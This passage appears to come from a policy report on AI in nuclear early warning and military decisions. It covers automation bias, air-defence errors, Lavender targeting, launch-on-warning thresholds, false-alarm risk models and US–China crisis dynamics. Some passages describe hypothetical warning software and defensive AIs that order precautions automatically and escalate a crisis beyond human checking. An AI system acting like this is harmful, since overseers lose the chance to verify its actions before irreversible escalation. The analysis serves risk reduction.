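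Research on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites some experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and others in which they relied on it less. The effect of effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A warning centre could therefore put the raw infrared images next to the program's answer, so that an officer doesn't have to search for them.

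Better software may make the checker's job harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A warning system that produced one false alarm in 900 years would be excellent, but its crews would never have seen one.

### Playing the president

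Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to study the last person in the chain. Participants play an American president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, participants have 15 minutes to respond and can choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021.

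Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. While the work was still under way, Kütt similarly said in a Guardian report (reposted by ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*) that very few people had decided not to respond.

Participants in Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) had full authority and a few minutes to think, but no independent way to find out whether the attack was real. Their behaviour suggests that a president can't be relied on to stop a false alarm that has passed everyone else. The study didn't measure automation bias, because it looked at nuclear decisions in general and didn't compare an AI warning with a human one. A real president might also be more careful than a volunteer wearing a headset. Weiner and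 Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, so other researchers can examine how participants reasoned about the uncertainty.

### The record of automated air defence

Air-defence crews regularly face a smaller version of the same problem. They may have only a minute or two to decide whether an object on a screen is an attacking missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The operators failed to catch these errors, partly because established practice favoured the automated settings.

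The cruiser USS Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew mistook an approaching airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had collected accurate data, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misread the data on height, speed and bearing and thought the airliner was descending to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that the airliner was at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

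Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The check between officers also failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigation faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. The machine's displays may also have contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon decided to modify them afterwards.

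The 1988 findings support the claim that Aegis measured the flight correctly and the crew misinterpreted the measurements. Kahn and colleagues go beyond these findings when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a nearby ship, USS Sides, independently identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. At the speed Fogarty found, the airliner would have needed more than a minute to cover the nine miles that still separated it from the Vincennes. The correct identification didn't reach the Vincennes's captain in time.

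Crews need a way to tell when the machine is wrong, because general advice to trust or distrust automation wouldn't have worked in both cases. The passengers in 1988 would have been saved if the crew had trusted the machine's measurements more, whereas less trust in the machine might have saved the airmen in 2003.

In Gaza, Israel used an AI system called Lavender to choose targets on the ground. It identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that people often approved Lavender's suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite an error rate of about 10%. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, Lavender wrongly identified about 3,700 people.

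Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the machine still made the wrong identifications, but the main human decision was the commanders' choice of threshold rather than an operator's hasty approval. Giving operators more time wouldn't have changed that choice.

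The causes of mistakes in the 2026 war with Iran are less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in April 2026 that targeting errors had occurred and that it was uncertain whether analysts could properly assess the AI's recommendations. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but not to look for independent evidence.

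### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons or military AI.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons | How AI may influence the warning that a leader receives |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the need for human action to carry out a president's order | What a person must be able to check before the president decides |
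| Political declaration on military AI, 2023, with nearly 60 countries by October 2024 | Training for people who use military AI, to reduce automation bias | How much time and information those people must have |
| Draft text from a UN expert group, May 2025 | Measures against automation bias in autonomous weapons | Nuclear warning, because the group deals with conventional weapons |

The first two commitments, which Singer (2026) cites in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, protect the final decision. The other two, described by Kahn and colleagues, deal more directly with how well people check the machine's answer. General Cotton's promise to keep a person in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision comes closest to covering early warning, but it doesn't specify what that person must have. A government could keep all four commitments and still have a president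 launch because of a false alarm that nobody had been able to check.

### Could the screen settle the decision?

Singer argues that leaders won't hand nuclear decisions to AI, mainly for political reasons. Elected leaders are confident in their own judgement and would face a public outcry if they did, while authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer also doubts that leaders would blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement.

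This argument is persuasive about formal authority, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine give the launch order and the armed forces have little need for a machine that does. It is less reassuring about early warning. A president can have strong views about whether to retaliate, but can't judge from experience whether missiles are crossing the Arctic. If every officer reports a large attack with high confidence, even a leader who distrusts AI may think the only options are to launch the silo missiles or lose them.

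Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is this kind of reliance, not autonomy itself. Singer partly agrees, warning that people decide badly under stress and tend to fix on the first ideas that come up, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Singer's argument suggests that a machine is unlikely to make the formal decision, but a machine's report could still leave a president with little real choice.

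Past false alarms are evidence against the most pessimistic view of human checking. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected alarming displays after looking at data from the sensors, and in 1983 Petrov rejected one without waiting for radar. They could do this because they had other evidence or good reasons for doubt. AI would weaken this protection if it combined every source into one answer and hid the differences between them, but it could strengthen the protection by showing a crew which sensors disagreed and letting them inspect the data.

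Even a well-designed display can't make the radar report arrive sooner. Falcone and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the president has to decide. Under their "decide-under-attack" policy, based on a proposal by the former NORAD commander James Winnefeld, the president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel it if the alarm proved false. The watch officer could keep checking after sending the first report, and the commander could wait for data from more sensors. However, an attacker could exploit the policy by faking a convincing warning and cutting communications before the president could cancel the order.

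## What each kind of error costs under each retaliation policy

The harm from a warning error depends on how the government plans to respond to a warning. A false alarm could start a nuclear war under launch on warning, whereas a president who waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating would find that none had happened. The table compares three kinds of error under the two policies.

| Error | Launch on warning | Retaliation after impact |
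|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The president may start a nuclear war by mistake | Leaders take shelter and bombers take off, then return |
| Missed attack | The attack destroys half to three-quarters of the silo missiles, and the surviving forces retaliate | The same |
| Late or uncertain answer | The president must launch on weak evidence or give up the option | Leaders and bombers have less time to escape, but the decision can wait |

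### What follows from each error

If the president launched on a false alarm, nobody could undo the mistake, because crews can't disable ICBMs after launch, as Hays notes. Russia would then detect a real attack. In Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, the nuclear security researcher Sébastien Philippe expects that Russia would almost certainly respond with its own arsenal.

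In the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, American officials estimated that a full-force strike would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half its population, and that the forces on alert alone would kill about 80 million. Arsenals are smaller today, but these estimates leave out everyone a Soviet response would have killed.

A missed attack has much the same result under either policy. A president who receives no warning can't launch on it, so even a state that plans to launch on warning needs forces that can survive an attack. In *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp estimate how many of the 400 American silo missiles would survive. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four Russian attacks. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 missiles, and one with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles left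 about 102. The simulations favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile worked perfectly and that no explosion disturbed the warheads that followed.

Russia may soon be able to attack with more warheads than Montoya and Kemp assumed. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers.

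An attack on the silos would also kill many civilians. Philippe and his colleagues simulated the fallout from an 800-kiloton explosion at each of 450 silos, using the winds on every day of 2021. The number of deaths ranged from 340,000 to 4.6 million and averaged 1.4 million. Without advance warning and at least four days in shelter, twice as many people could die. A missed attack could therefore cause more than a million additional deaths, although people far downwind would still have some time to take shelter after the explosions. Estimates vary widely. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* reports a Pentagon calculation from the 1970s of about 800,000 deaths from an attack on 1,054 silos, assuming extensive civil defence.

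Under launch on warning, a warning that arrives too late has the same effect as a missed attack, and an uncertain warning forces the president to choose before anyone can resolve the doubt. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of how NORAD handled uncertain warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and agreement between any two was enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Under such a rule, an AI system that failed during a crisis could make an attack seem more likely.

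If a government waits for impact before retaliating, its analysts can keep assessing an uncertain warning until nuclear-detonation sensors confirm an attack or the predicted time of impact passes.

### How sure a president would have to be

A president who has received an alarm can launch now or wait for impact. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of launching on a false alarm, and B the benefit, in a real attack, of launching before impact instead of after. Launching is better on average only if

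p × B > (1 − p) × C

This gives a threshold probability of

p* = C / (C + B)

If C and B are equal, the president should launch when the probability that the attack is real exceeds 50%. That threshold rises to about 91% if C is 10 times B, and to about 99% if C is 100 times B.

In terms of odds, launching makes sense only if p / (1 − p) is greater than C / B. The table applies this rule to the alarms discussed earlier, where a severe crisis means a 1% chance of attack per day.

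| Alarm | Chance that it is real | Launching makes sense only if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor, peacetime | 9% | 0.1 × B |
| Both kinds, a tenth of false alarms shared, peacetime | 49% | 1 × B |
| Both kinds, no shared false alarms, peacetime | 99.7% | 360 × B |
| One kind of sensor, severe crisis | 97% | 36 × B |
| Both kinds, a tenth of false alarms shared, severe crisis | 99.7% | 360 × B |

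If C is 100 times B, only two of these alarms would justify a launch. One would do so only if the sensors have no faults in common, which no feasible test can establish. The other would do so only if the president is right that the daily chance of attack is 1%. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, that alarm would be real only 78% of the time.

### Why submarines make waiting less costly

The threshold depends heavily on B, which is easy to overestimate. Launching early doesn't stop the warheads already in flight. Montoya and Kemp point out that the same number of nuclear weapons would explode on American soil whether the United States launched before or after the first explosion.

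Launching early saves ICBMs that the attack would have destroyed, but ICBMs carry only a minority of deployed American warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,770 warheads are deployed. An earlier breakdown of the same total by Kristensen and colleagues puts 400 on ICBMs, about 970 on submarine missiles and 300 at bomber bases.

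If the United States launched on warning, it would have up to 1,370 warheads on its land-based and submarine missiles. If it waited and only 102 silo missiles survived, it would have up to 1,072, or 22% fewer. Some submarines are always in port, so fewer warheads would be available under either policy. Without submarines, waiting would reduce the missile force by 75%.

Even the 22% may overstate the loss. Montoya and Kemp calculate that a full American strike would use 300 of the 400 silo missiles against Russia's nuclear bases and silos. After an all-out Russian attack, those targets would be largely empty. The United States would then have about 102 silo missiles for the remaining targets, compared with 100 in the original plan.

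This reasoning assumes that Russia has fired everything. If it held missiles back, a prompt American strike might destroy some of them before they could kill anyone, which would raise B. Military planners call this damage limitation. It works only if Russia doesn't launch those missiles during the half hour before the American ones arrive. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation.

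Suppose that launching on a false alarm would kill 100 million people. For the threshold to be as low as 99%, B, the benefit of launching early in a real attack, would have to be worth about a million lives. For a threshold of 90%, it would have to be worth 11 million.

### Moral objections to the calculation

A president following the rule with a 99% threshold would accept up to a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable because the victims would include tens of millions of people who had threatened no one. In their view, no benefit could outweigh the duty not to kill them.

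Retaliation may also not be a benefit at all. Once an attack is under way, firing back mostly kills people who had no say in the attack. If it neither saves lives nor prevents further attacks, B could be zero or negative, and no alarm would justify launching early. A defender of deterrence would answer that the threat to retaliate saves lives by preventing attacks. That supports having the ability to retaliate, which submarines already provide, but it is a weaker reason to launch before impact.

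C also depends on whose deaths are counted. A president who counted only American lives would get a lower C, but it would still be very high because of the Russian response. Barrett and colleagues note that a large nuclear war could severely reduce food production for years and might lead to human extinction. If C includes people in neutral countries and future generations, p* is so close to 100% that no warning system could reach it.

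A government that keeps the option to launch on warning implicitly accepts some risk of a mistaken launch, even if it never calculates that risk. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon assumed the danger of a surprise attack in an earlier Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, without comparing that danger with the added risk of a mistaken launch.

### Models of war by false alarm

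Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) uses NORAD's data on false alarms and assumes that the superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. It estimates that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Leaders could still refuse to launch, and the estimate assumes that a crisis is already under way, so it is not the overall probability of war.

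In models of this kind, an alarm becomes dangerous if officers can't explain it before the decision time runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where y is the average number of minutes needed to explain one. Suppose that y is two minutes and that possible threats arrive at the 1983 rate of 255 a year, or about 21 in a 30-day crisis. With ten minutes to decide, there is a 13% chance that at least one alarm outlasts the decision time. With five minutes, the chance is 82%. If AI helped officers explain alarms in one minute on average, it would fall back to 13%. Explaining false alarms twice as fast is therefore as useful in this model as doubling the decision time.

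Barrett and colleagues went further and estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. Their model follows an alarm through the three levels of American conference call and then to a leader's decision. Its main assumptions are:

- False alarms occur as often as NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 indicate.
- The most likely rate of serious crises between the two countries is one every 50 years, and each lasts 13 to 30 days.
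- Both countries normally require two kinds of sensor to agree, but accept one kind in a crisis.
- Russia's system works much like the American one.

They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Annual probability | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

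The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom, mainly because some of the most important inputs are close to guesses. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical formula that starts by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. From that one case, the formula gives an average launch probability of one in three, which many people would consider far too high.

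The historical record isn't enough to determine the annual risk. Even if it were 2%, there would be a 36% chance of getting through the 51 years from 1975 to 2026 without such a war. Hellman, another researcher who has estimated the risk of nuclear war, notes that even at 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience one.

The model is also a poor guide to how much AI could reduce the risk by preventing false alarms. Its risk estimate falls less than proportionally when false alarms become rarer, partly because fewer past false alarms provide less evidence that officers reliably reject them.

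### Dropping launch on warning

The most direct way to make speed less important is to stop planning to launch before impact. According to Montoya and Kemp, three former heads of Strategic Command, Generals Butler, Habiger and Cartwright, have argued for this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the option of launching before impact but said that the United States doesn't rely on it for a credible response. Montoya and Kemp add that a president would retaliate against a real attack under either policy, so launching early makes retaliation more likely only when the alarm is false. If submarines or silos became much more vulnerable, the United States could restore the option.

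Defenders of prompt launch fear a disarming strike, one that destroys so much of the force that retaliation is no longer a serious threat. According to the National Security Archive, Cold War planners found it wholly unacceptable to base strategy on absorbing a Soviet first strike. In 1959, the White House adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that sensors could provide time to fire American missiles before they were destroyed. Today, Russia would have to find and destroy the American submarines at sea as well as the silos, and Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable.

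Supporters of silo missiles also argue that they force an enemy to make an enormous attack. In 1978, Philippe recounts, the head of the Air Force called them "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* similarly calls the silos highly survivable against all but multiple strikes from powerful warheads. This is a reason to have silos, but it doesn't require launching on warning, because waiting is safer when each silo takes more warheads to destroy.

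The loss of leaders and communications is a more serious worry, because surviving submarines are useful only if someone can order them to fire. Hays describes how Navy aircraft trailing long antennas would send this order at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate seawater, but warns that communicating with submarines would be difficult in wartime. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell the captain what to do if all contact is lost, but there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

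If an attack killed the president and cut these links, waiting could mean not retaliating at all, and B would be much larger than an estimate based on the missile count. Launching early would reduce this danger, but so would more command aircraft, better radio links and a clear line of succession, none of which requires a decision within minutes.

### Lowering alert levels

A government can also make its missiles slower to launch, for instance by setting a safety switch in each silo that a crew would have to go there to reverse. Even a president who believed a false alarm could not then act on it immediately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping missiles on high alert increases the risk of a mistaken launch without appreciably improving security.

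Lower alert would also help with faults unrelated to early warning. On 10 January 1984, a computer glitch produced a message that a Minuteman missile with three nuclear warheads was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to stop the missile, according to Montoya and Kemp, although the officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk.

Defenders of high alert worry that if one side began making its missiles ready again in a crisis, the other might think it was preparing to attack and hurry to ready its own. It is also hard for either side to verify that the other has lowered its alert level.

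To get around this, Podvig has proposed that each country secretly take its missiles off alert part of the time. An attacker would never know when, so it would have to assume they were ready. Barrett and colleagues tested the idea in their model and compared it with keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs.

| Change | Median annual risk if one country does it | If both do |
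|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Off alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Submarines kept far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In the model, one country moving its submarines would reduce the risk as much as both countries going off alert half of the time. Both measures could also create new dangers. One side might learn to detect when the other's missiles were off alert, or secretly move its submarines back for a surprise attack once the other had stopped expecting one.

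### Using AI only to reject false alarms

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alarm is false. Sankaran argues that in past crises, people such as Petrov prevented disaster by finding another explanation for the warning or distrusting it. Another example is Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness when parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during Able Archer in 1983. An official review later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The algorithm could give officers better grounds than instinct for doubting an alarm.

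Such a program might check a suspected launch against the sun's position, the satellite catalogue, announced tests and the sensor's recent behaviour. Parts of this already exist. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also detect sensor faults from unusual patterns in the readings.

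Speed is less dangerous in explaining a false alarm than in identifying an attack. If the program finds a good explanation for the warning in a second, officers can check it and stand down sooner, and if it finds none, they carry on as they would today. Developers can also test the program against thousands of real launches to measure how often it wrongly dismisses one as a false alarm, though they can't test it under the conditions of a large attack.

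Suppose the program rejects 90% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. In the peacetime example with one kind of sensor, the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises from 9% to about 50%, but the share of attacks the system misses rises from 1% to 2%.

Defenders of prompt launch would object to those additional missed attacks. An enemy could also try to cause them, for example by making a sensor appear faulty just before a real strike or by disguising the first launch as an announced test. Under retaliation after impact, leaders and bombers would lose their chance to escape if the program wrongly rejected a real alarm, but the submarines could still respond. Under launch on warning, the United States could also lose up to three-quarters of its silo missiles. Officers could limit the harm by checking the program's explanation instead of letting it cancel the alarm.

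Officers may also treat the program's failure to find an innocent explanation as confirmation of an attack. In the crisis example, an alarm from one kind of sensor is real 97% of the time. If the program would have rejected 90% of false alarms, its failure to reject this one raises the probability of an attack to 99.7%, enough to pass a 99% launch threshold. But developers would have measured the 90% on familiar faults. If the program could explain only 10% of unfamiliar faults, its failure to explain the alarm would be almost no evidence against an unfamiliar fault, and the probability of an attack should stay at about 97%.

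## How shorter decision times change a crisis

In a crisis between nuclear states, each government watches the other for signs of an attack and knows the other is doing the same. A faster warning system in one country can therefore change what the other country's leaders fear and how quickly they think they must act.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would be glad to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to fire. Schelling called the military version the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack."

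A little arithmetic shows when this fear becomes dangerous. Suppose a government expects L₁ deaths among its own people if it strikes first and L₂ if the enemy does, and let q be the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting costs q × L₂ deaths on average, so striking first looks better only if

q > L₁ / L₂

(This leaves out everyone killed on the other side, so it describes a frightened government and not a good one.)

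Horowitz and colleagues quote Schelling's condition for stability, which is that neither side, by striking first, "can destroy the other's ability to strike back". When this condition holds, striking first saves few lives. If a country would lose 95 million people after striking first (L₁) and 100 million after being struck first (L₂), its government would have to be 95% sure that an attack was coming for a first strike to reduce expected deaths. If a first strike could destroy enough enemy missiles to cut L₁ to 40 million, the government would need to be only 40% sure.

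Fear on one side also increases fear on the other. Let a be the suspicion that each side would have from direct evidence alone, and r the share of the other side's suspicion that it adds to its own. If the two sides are alike, q = a + r × q, which gives

q = a / (1 − r)

If a is 5%, q is 10% when r is 0.5 and 50% when r is 0.9. A q of 50% is above the 40% threshold but below the 95% one. Having more time helps keep r low, because leaders can find out whether the other side's fear is turning into preparations for an attack. If they have only minutes, they are more likely to assume that it is.

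### Less time for messages and second thoughts

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that President Kennedy and his advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Several advisers who had first favoured an air strike changed their minds. Blair's timeline, by contrast, leaves a president seven minutes. Kennedy was dealing with missiles on the ground rather than in flight, but faster intelligence software could also shorten this earlier, slower part of a crisis.

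RSIS distinguishes warning from interpretation. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and consider how their own response will look. They also need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an explanation. Faster warnings may therefore lead them to take more precautions before anyone understands what the warnings mean.

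### Authority given in advance and forces on alert

A leader who might have no time to decide can authorise others in advance to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances. Retaliation then no longer depends on one person surviving, but more people could make a mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 0.5% chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one would do so.

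The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter was clearly dangerous, but it did not act until it detected signs of an explosion. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would not depend on the leader's survival.

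Governments can also save time by raising the alert level of their forces early. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, so a Chinese leader who expected very little notice of an attack would have a reason to start fitting warheads sooner. American satellites might detect the activity, and analysts would have to decide whether China was protecting itself or preparing to strike.

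### Two warning systems that react to each other

Precautions become most dangerous when both sides respond to them automatically. Suppose that country A's satellites mistake sunlight for missiles from country B. The table compares what might happen at roughly today's speed with what might happen if software in both countries assessed warnings instantly and ordered precautions by itself. In both cases the other side notices an action two minutes after it is ordered. At today's speed, people take three minutes to assess each new sign. A's radars can check the alarm at minute 12. (The example is invented, apart from the times for A's own warning and briefing, which follow the earlier timeline.)

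| Minute | Today's speed | Machine speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's satellites report a launch | A's satellites report a launch, and A's software orders its bombers into the air |
| 3 | | B detects the bombers, and B's software orders its own into the air |
| 4 | A orders its bombers into the air | |
| 5 | | A detects B's bombers and raises the alert level of its missile crews |
| 6 | B detects A's bombers | |
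| 7 | | A's president has been briefed. B detects the higher alert and moves its mobile missiles out of their bases |
| 9 | B orders its bombers into the air | A detects the moving missiles |
| 10 | A's president has been briefed | |
| 11 | A detects B's bombers | |
| 12 | A's radars find no missiles | A's radars find no missiles |

At today's speed, A's president waits two minutes between the briefing and the radar report, and B's bombers look like confirmation of an attack during only one of those minutes. At machine speed, the president has three more minutes to decide, but all three come before the radar report. B's bombers are already in the air when the briefing ends, so they look like confirmation for the whole wait.

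A's officers could easily misread that evidence. Suppose the original alarm had a 27% chance of being real, and the officers think B's bombers are ten times as likely to take off if B has attacked. By Bayes' rule, the take-off raises the probability to about 78%. If they treat the mobile missiles the same way, it reaches 97%. But B was reacting to A's bombers and would have done the same whether or not it had attacked, so the probability should have stayed at 27%.

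Software could partly correct for this by recording A's own actions and discounting anything B might have done in response. A simpler remedy is to choose precautions that B can't see. RSIS proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. If A had only woken its leaders and checked its sensors, B would have had nothing to react to.

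Computer networks can react to each other even faster, because nothing has to fly. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country interprets the response as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

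### The 90-second estimate

A government can also fear speed that its opponent doesn't have. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 23 November 2026, which was based on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one study, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the US takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

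The quoted sentence doesn't specify which steps the 90 seconds cover. If they start when the enemy launches its missiles, 90 seconds is physically too short for a confirmed warning. Infrared satellites need about 60 seconds to detect the plumes, and radar can't confirm an ICBM attack for at least ten minutes.

In Blair's timeline, the process from first detection to the president's decision now takes up to 16 minutes. That is close to the lower of the researchers' traditional figures, if those figures cover only the same period. Cutting the process to a minute and a half would mean removing 14 and a half minutes. Instant identification would save at most three, so the other 11 and a half would have to come from the conference, the briefing and the president's deliberation. The United States could do that only by letting the president approve a machine's recommendation almost immediately or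 by removing the president from the decision, and its public commitments on human control rule out the second option. Its ICBMs would still need at least another five minutes to leave their silos.

The estimate is more plausible if it covers only staff work, such as listing possible responses once the data have arrived, and not the decision itself.

A faster American decision also wouldn't make American missiles fly faster, so China would have as much warning of missiles in flight as before. But it could have less time before a launch. If its mobile missiles left their bases for an exercise, Beijing might once have expected a quarter of an hour to explain, but a Chinese planner who believed the 90-second figure would expect almost no time.

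Such beliefs matter even if they are wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. If China shortened its procedures because of a mistaken estimate, the change in its behaviour would be real, and the United States might respond to it. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) similarly thinks that widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate strategy, increasingly shape the two countries' nuclear relationship.

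The larger Chinese fear is that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles. It builds on an older fear that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces, which a scholar at China's National Defense University wrote about in 2018, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. AI could make such weapons more effective by searching satellite images for mobile launchers. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that an attacker has to keep track of a launcher until a weapon reaches it. A truck that drives at 40 km an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight can end up anywhere within 20 km of where a satellite photographed it, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres if the terrain allows. The attacker would have to track nearly every launcher this way at the same time.

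### China's early-warning counterstrike posture

China appears to be building its own ability to launch on warning, which it calls an early-warning counterstrike. The Pentagon assessed in its 2025 report on the Chinese military that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect ICBMs so that it can launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes.

Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, look for signs that China also follows dual phenomenology. It has both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, conclude that it probably lacks a rule requiring both to report an attack. Their evidence is indirect:

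- A 2020 Chinese military textbook calls for rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert, and hardly mentions false alarms.
- A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American analysts.
- The military praised a research director in its missile force for removing security measures that slowed down command and control.
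- Several studies by authors linked to the armed forces combine data from different sensors into a single answer, which can make it hard to tell which sensor detected what.

If they are right, a Chinese leader could receive an alarm that only one kind of sensor supports. In the earlier peacetime example, such an alarm had a 9% chance of being real.

Some Chinese analysts expect AI to solve this problem. They think it could improve the sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have also studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. This work could make each sensor more reliable, but combining the sensors' outputs into a single answer would still lose much of the protection that independent sensors provide.

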